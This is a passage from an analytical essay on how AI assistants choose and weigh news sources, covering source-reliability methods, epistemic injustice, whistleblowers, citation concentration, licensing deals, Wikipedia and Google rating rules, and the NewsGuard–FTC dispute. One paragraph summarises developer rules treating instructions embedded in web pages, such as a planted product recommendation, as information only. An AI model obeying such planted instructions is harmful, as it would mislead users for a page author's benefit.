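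One reply is that everyone judges sources partly by what they already believe, and usually should. A website that puts Paris in Germany deserves less trust on other subjects too. This justifies letting a model judge sources against its memory of settled facts, but not on recent events or disputed questions, where its memory is least reliable and its choice of sources matters most.

Designers can also rely less on the model's memory. Reliability-Aware RAG compares sources with one another and discards any answer that the source's own documents do not support. A model with no relevant document often answers from memory, and without the second step, that answer would be attributed to the source. In one test with mostly unreliable sources, omitting this step reduced accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%. But comparing sources means relying on the majority instead of the model's memory, which does not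 help if most sources copied the same mistake.

A better reply is to start from facts that come from neither the model nor the majority. When Google's researchers initialised their method with Freebase, a large database of facts, its average squared error in judging claims fell from 0.105 to 0.054. However, they also used Freebase to decide which claims were true when they measured the error, so part of the improvement may only reflect agreement with Freebase. Regulators' notices, election counts and match results are safer starting points, because a source usually has to make its claim before anyone knows the outcome.

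Leaving the disputed claim out of the record also helps. In the example with four websites, A's weight fell to 91% after the first round only because it had lost the vote on the disputed recall. If that recall had been left out, A would have had a weight of 100% and C and D 30% each, and the method would have reached the right answer sooner.

Combining these kinds of evidence still requires trusting something at the start. Schlichtkrull points out that a background check is written from web pages, which might need background checks of their own, without end. He suggests letting users expand a check as far as they like, until they reach a source they already trust. For a recall, that might take one step, to the regulator's notice. For an anonymous official's opinion of the heater, the checks may never reach anything the user can verify, and an assistant should then say who made the claim without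 vouching for it.

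## Who gains, who loses and who decides if assistants favour reputable sources?

An assistant that gives a higher starting estimate to sources with much to lose has to give a lower one to everybody else, including people who have little to lose only because nobody ever gave them a title, a job or a platform. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who defended judging each speaker separately) explained how disbelief can wrong such speakers. She defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. One of her examples is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black defendant whom a white jury disbelieves against the evidence.

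Fricker also describes people who are never asked what they know, because others have already assumed they have nothing useful to say. A search tool that never fetches a minority community's newspaper excludes that paper's reporters in much the same way.

Discounting an unknown source may not meet Fricker's definition, since she excludes innocent mistakes, and lacking information about someone isn't prejudice. Elizabeth Anderson's *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012) extends the idea to cover such cases. Hearers use education and standard grammar as markers of credibility. Each hearer may do so innocently, but a group that got worse schooling will lose credibility with all of them. A career or a famous employer is a similar marker, and past discrimination affected who has one.

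An assistant can fairly give less weight to sources without standing if they really are wrong more often, and its users need it to do so. The fairness objection is strongest when lack of standing makes good sources look less reliable than they are, because the assistant's accuracy then suffers too. Suppose three newspapers in a regional language investigate a factory fire independently, and each is right 80% of the time. A national outlet that is right 90% of the time reports the opposite. The three reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, against the national outlet's 9, so the local papers are probably right. An assistant that knows nothing about them and assumes 60% accuracy would calculate a combined ratio of only 3.4 and believe the national outlet.

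Searching in the local language doesn't always help smaller outlets. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) found that when people questioned AI systems in their own country's language, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. The result comes from 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and Carragher warns that conclusions from this dataset are hard to defend statistically. If the result holds, an independent newspaper in a country with a large state press could be at a disadvantage in every language.

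### Whistleblowers and anonymous witnesses

Someone without a public reputation may risk far more than a newspaper does. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with an illness like SARS. Police made him sign a letter admitting to false statements. He died of COVID-19 in February 2020, and the police withdrew the reprimand the next month. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked government agencies above social media users, so they would probably have favoured the police's account over his.

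Li got into trouble for a true claim. An employee who reveals that her company hid a defect may also lose her job because she is right. Like Loi's tobacco executive, both lose something by speaking at all. Their willingness to speak is evidence that they are telling the truth only if people with false stories are less willing to take the risk.

Suppose there is a 4% chance that an employee posts an anonymous warning when a heater company is hiding a defect, and a 0.2% chance when it isn't. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 20. If a new law fully protected employees who speak out, the chances might rise to 12% and 2%. The public would get three times as many true warnings, but each warning would have a likelihood ratio of only 6, because the law would also encourage employees with grudges.

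An assistant usually can't tell whether the writer is an employee. If there is also a 1.8% chance that a rival company posts a fake warning, whether or not there is a defect, the original ratio of 20 drops to about 3. A newspaper could bring the ratio most of the way back to 20 by checking the employee's identity and publishing her account without her name. It would be risking its own reputation on her being who she says she is.

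A ratio of 3 is still some evidence. If hidden defects are rare, the assistant shouldn't state that the company hid one, but it could look for complaints about fires in the regulator's database. A system that filters out anonymous posts before the model reads them would never start that search.

### How citations could reinforce themselves

If assistants cite established outlets, people may think better of those outlets as a result, and developers may then train new models on what those people write. An outlet's early lead in reputation could grow with each generation of models, even if the outlet is no more accurate than others.

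Suppose two equally accurate newspapers have 60% and 40% of the public standing in their market. If assistants cite them in those proportions, their shares stay the same. But if citations follow the square of standing, the first paper gets 69% of them (3,600 ÷ 5,200). If standing then adjusts to match citations, the first paper's share of citations rises to 84% in the next round and 96% in the one after. The process is slower when people also form opinions in other ways. If half of each paper's standing always comes from its original reputation, the first paper ends up with 75% of the standing and 90% of the citations.

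There is good evidence that AI citations are concentrated. Carragher measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which regulators use to assess mergers. The index squares each outlet's percentage share and adds the results. If four outlets split a country's news traffic 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the traffic scores 3,000. If an assistant gives the same outlets 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of its citations, the citations score 4,350, or 1.45 times as high. The table gives the median of this ratio across countries.

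| System | Outlets counted separately | Outlets grouped by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

The systems' most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The median correlation between the systems' rankings of outlets was 0.65, but it would have been about 0.26 if popularity were all the rankings had in common. A reader who consults a second assistant may therefore get a less independent second opinion than she expects.

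Some concentration is unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few links. The prompts behind these figures were also in English and weighted towards the United States. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, an earlier analysis of real conversations, found that the 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's.

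The rest of the loop is less certain. Carragher cites an estimate that people click on only about one AI citation in twenty, so a citation may bring an outlet little traffic, though it could still make the outlet's name more familiar. Nobody appears to have followed the same outlets through several generations of models, which would be necessary to show that citation by one model raises an outlet's standing in the next.

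If the loop exists, it would also change what outlets have to lose. A new outlet that assistants never cite may never earn a trust premium, so it has less reason to be careful. The assistants' low rating of it would then be partly self-fulfilling.

### Licensing deals and blocked crawlers

An outlet's presence in AI answers also depends on contracts. OpenAI has signed about 40 licensing deals with publishers, according to Press Gazette, and these bring publishers extra prominence in ChatGPT as well as payment. Most are with large English-language companies. The Reuters Institute reports that publishers have been choosing either to sign with AI companies or to sue them, and that OpenAI seems to make one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that this leaves small and medium-sized publishers struggling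 to earn money from their work or protect it.

Even a very reputable source can disappear from an assistant's answers if it blocks AI companies. For *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. It never cited the BBC, Britain's most trusted news outlet, which has tried to keep AI companies out. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers, although the BBC had threatened to sue it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found a similar split on questions taken from the BBC's own reporting. Grok 4 cited the BBC 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never. An assistant that respects a publisher's wishes may therefore have to rely on less reputable sites that cover the same story.

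It is harder to tell whether the deals bring citations. Gemini also used the *Guardian* more than any other source, in 53% of its answers, so the newspaper's lead on ChatGPT may have little to do with its contract with OpenAI. A study by two marketing companies, OtterlyAI and PressRanger, found that in June 2026 pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, 48% more than the 6.9 for other news pages. But the same publishers' pages got 46% more citations across all seven platforms in the study, so OpenAI may have signed publishers that every assistant cites often. The combined figure includes ChatGPT, however, so the two figures partly overlap.

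BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* seems to suggest the opposite, since only 2.94% of the news citations it counted went to publishers with confirmed OpenAI or Google partnerships. Publishers with deals therefore don't dominate the news citations in AI answers, but the deals could still have an effect. If those publishers produced only 1% of news pages, for example, they would be getting nearly three times their share of the citations.

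The best evidence for an effect may be a German comparison that The Decoder describes. ChatGPT's website featured outlets owned by Axel Springer, an OpenAI partner, while the version for software developers relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites. Both versions come from OpenAI, so the publishers' fame alone can't explain the difference. Something in the product must have contributed, which could be the contract or a different search tool.

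A licence to use a report is not evidence that the report is true. A user who sees the *Guardian* cited in most answers might reasonably assume that the assistant had judged it the best source, when the assistant may have chosen it only from the sources it was allowed to read.

### Rules that already exist

Wikipedia's editors have decided which sources to trust for more than twenty years. Under their guideline on reliable sources, publications should have a "reputation for fact-checking and accuracy", but reliability also depends on the claim. A heater company's website may be a good enough source for the company's address but not for the safety of its heaters. The guideline also allows biased sources if they are accurate.

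Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources they have argued about repeatedly, with categories ranging from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". The *Daily Mail* was the first source they deprecated, in 2017. They often rate parts of a publication separately. For example, they rate articles by *Forbes* staff as generally reliable, but not those by outside contributors, who publish on the same website with little editing. A single rating for the whole domain would miss that difference. Editors also warn against judging a source's quality by its absence from the list.

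Wikipedia's approach still leaves out what established publications overlook. In 2018, a few months before the physicist Donna Strickland won a Nobel Prize, an editor rejected a draft article about her because it didn't cite enough independent coverage of her.

Google employs thousands of people to rate the quality of its search results and publishes the instructions they follow. Raters consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, of which trust matters most. They look for independent accounts of a website rather than accept its own claims. Two of the rules would help people with little standing. First-hand experience counts, so a page by someone whose heater caught fire can rate well even if the writer has no credentials. Raters also may not treat a lack of information about a small organisation as a sign of low quality. Google uses the ratings to test whether changes to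 its search system improve the results, but they don't directly change any page's position.

AI developers' published rules cover whether a model should obey a document in more detail than whether it should believe one. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives web pages and other tool results no authority by default. If a page contains an instruction to recommend a product, ChatGPT should treat the instruction as information about the page. On disputed subjects, the model should describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and give them attention in proportion to the evidence. The model has to work out which sources are reliable.

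Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule about instructions in documents. It also says that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of content from "low-quality or unreliable websites", and that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. Neither document tells a model to rank sources by fame or by what they have to lose, though both are compatible with the weak form of the proposal. Both are much less specific than Wikipedia's list, and a newspaper couldn't use either to find out how an assistant treats it.

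### NewsGuard's labels in ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced that its reliability ratings now appeared in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. Subscribers install NewsGuard's browser extension, which adds a score beside each source the chatbot cites. The announcement mentions no involvement by OpenAI or Google. When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100 and advised "maximum caution".

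The extension labels an answer that the chatbot has already written. Nothing in the announcement suggests that ChatGPT or Gemini receives the scores, so the scores presumably don't affect which pages the chatbots choose or how much weight they give them. Only subscribers see the labels, and Mozilla says they must let the extension access their data on all websites. Of the 247 Mozilla users who reviewed the extension, 128 gave it five stars and 93 gave it one.

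NewsGuard says the labels are necessary because leading chatbots repeat false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news. That figure comes from NewsGuard's own tests, and chatbots did better in the test it ran with NPR.

Ratings have a much stronger effect in a chatbot that NewsGuard runs itself. NewsGuard says it answers from 12,000 publishers the company has judged reliable, and Pew Research Center notes that NewsGuard plans to share revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites. NewsGuard's rating of a publisher would then determine both whether the chatbot's users see the publisher's work and whether the publisher gets paid.

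The ratings are also at the centre of a legal dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in May 2025 demanded extensive records from NewsGuard, including records of its methods and customers. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers, which could be an illegal boycott. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argues that the agency can't have been retaliating against NewsGuard's journalism, because it sent similar demands to many organisations that had published no such journalism. He adds that staff had narrowed the demand and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published.

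In its lawsuit of February 2026, NewsGuard (2026) argues that it is not the government's job to decide the right balance of private opinion. Six months before the demand, Ferguson had accused NewsGuard by name of leading "collusive ad-boycotts". NewsGuard also objects to an FTC condition on the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, that stops them from using its ratings. According to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, the condition was not in the first draft, and Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low score, had filed 14 pages of comments asking for NewsGuard to be covered. FIRE, the free-speech group representing NewsGuard, says websites across the political spectrum have complained about low scores.

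The FTC dropped its demand for information from NewsGuard in April 2026, after three more advertising companies agreed to similar terms. FTC (2026) described that settlement as ending collusion between the largest agencies. NewsGuard said the settlement made the harm worse by cutting the company off from more customers. A judge then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). NewsGuard appealed, and by early October appeals judges had questioned its lawyer about the harm to the company (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). In a related case, another judge blocked an FTC demand to the campaign group Media Matters, and the FTC appealed (MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*).

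Both sides have a point that applies to assistants. If several AI companies bought the same list, an outlet with an unfair score could disappear from all of their answers, even if the companies hadn't colluded. But if officials can penalise the customers of a rating company they dislike, they could also use that power to influence which sources an assistant trusts. The settlement still allows the agencies to use ratings when an advertiser explicitly asks for them.

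### Disclosure, user control and appeal

Developers could start by disclosing how their assistants weigh sources. This is simple for a system that multiplies each page's score by a reliability number, because the developer can publish the number. But a language model's preferences come from training, and its developer may not know what they are. Asking the model is unreliable, since models' stated preferences often differ from their actual ones. The developer could instead run tests that swap the source names on identical articles, as Khan and colleagues did, and publish the results.

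Publishing every detail of how an assistant weighs sources would show forgers which signs of reputation to fake. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing its general rules and test results, and showing each publisher only its own assessment.

IPPR has proposed "nutrition labels" that would show where an assistant's answer came from, but labels covering only the cited pages would miss a lot. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 14,000 conversations with assistants that could search the web, and found that 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's came without the model explicitly fetching any page, so there was no source to label. Assistants also read relevant pages that they didn't cite. The labels would need to include these pages and say when licensing or blocking had limited the search.

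Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust or override an assistant's source preferences. A user might ask for more local newspapers, or for no outlets that a particular company owns. This would help smaller outlets whose readers already know about them, but it would also let users exclude every outlet that tells them something unwelcome. One safeguard is to let users control which sources they see but not how probable the assistant says a claim is. If a user has blocked Reuters, the assistant could still warn her that an outlet she excluded reports a different recall figure.

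User choice probably won't improve the defaults by itself. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* analysed 1,534 comparisons in which people chose between two answers that both cited news. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets significantly affected which answer they preferred. A company that trains its assistant to please users would therefore get little encouragement to choose better sources.

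Sources also need a way to correct mistakes, such as when models confuse two organisations with similar web addresses. Existing systems differ widely in what they offer.

| System | Who judges the source | How the source can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's list | Volunteer editors, in public | Anyone can reopen the discussion |
| Google's quality raters | Paid raters following published instructions | Not needed for a single rating, which doesn't move the page |
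| NewsGuard | The company's analysts | Comment before publication, or change its practices and ask for a new review |
| ChatGPT and Claude | Mostly the model | The developers' published principles provide no procedure |

Under a fair procedure, a publisher would learn what the assistant has got wrong about it and could submit evidence, such as a corrected story or a new owner, and someone other than the original reviewer would decide. Even then, large publishers would benefit most, because they can pay people to write 14-page comments. A hobbyist who logs recalls under a pseudonym might have to give up her anonymity to complain.

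She would gain more from an assistant that checked her work without being asked. Under the starting estimates used earlier, she needed 15 correct claims in a row to match an untested newspaper, but an assistant that never opens her site can't count any of them. A developer could set aside a small share of automated searches for unfamiliar sources and compare those sources' old claims with regulators' notices. At one check a month, she would catch up in 15 months. An anonymous witness who speaks only once can't build a record, so a journalist or regulator who can confirm her identity in private would still have to vouch for her.
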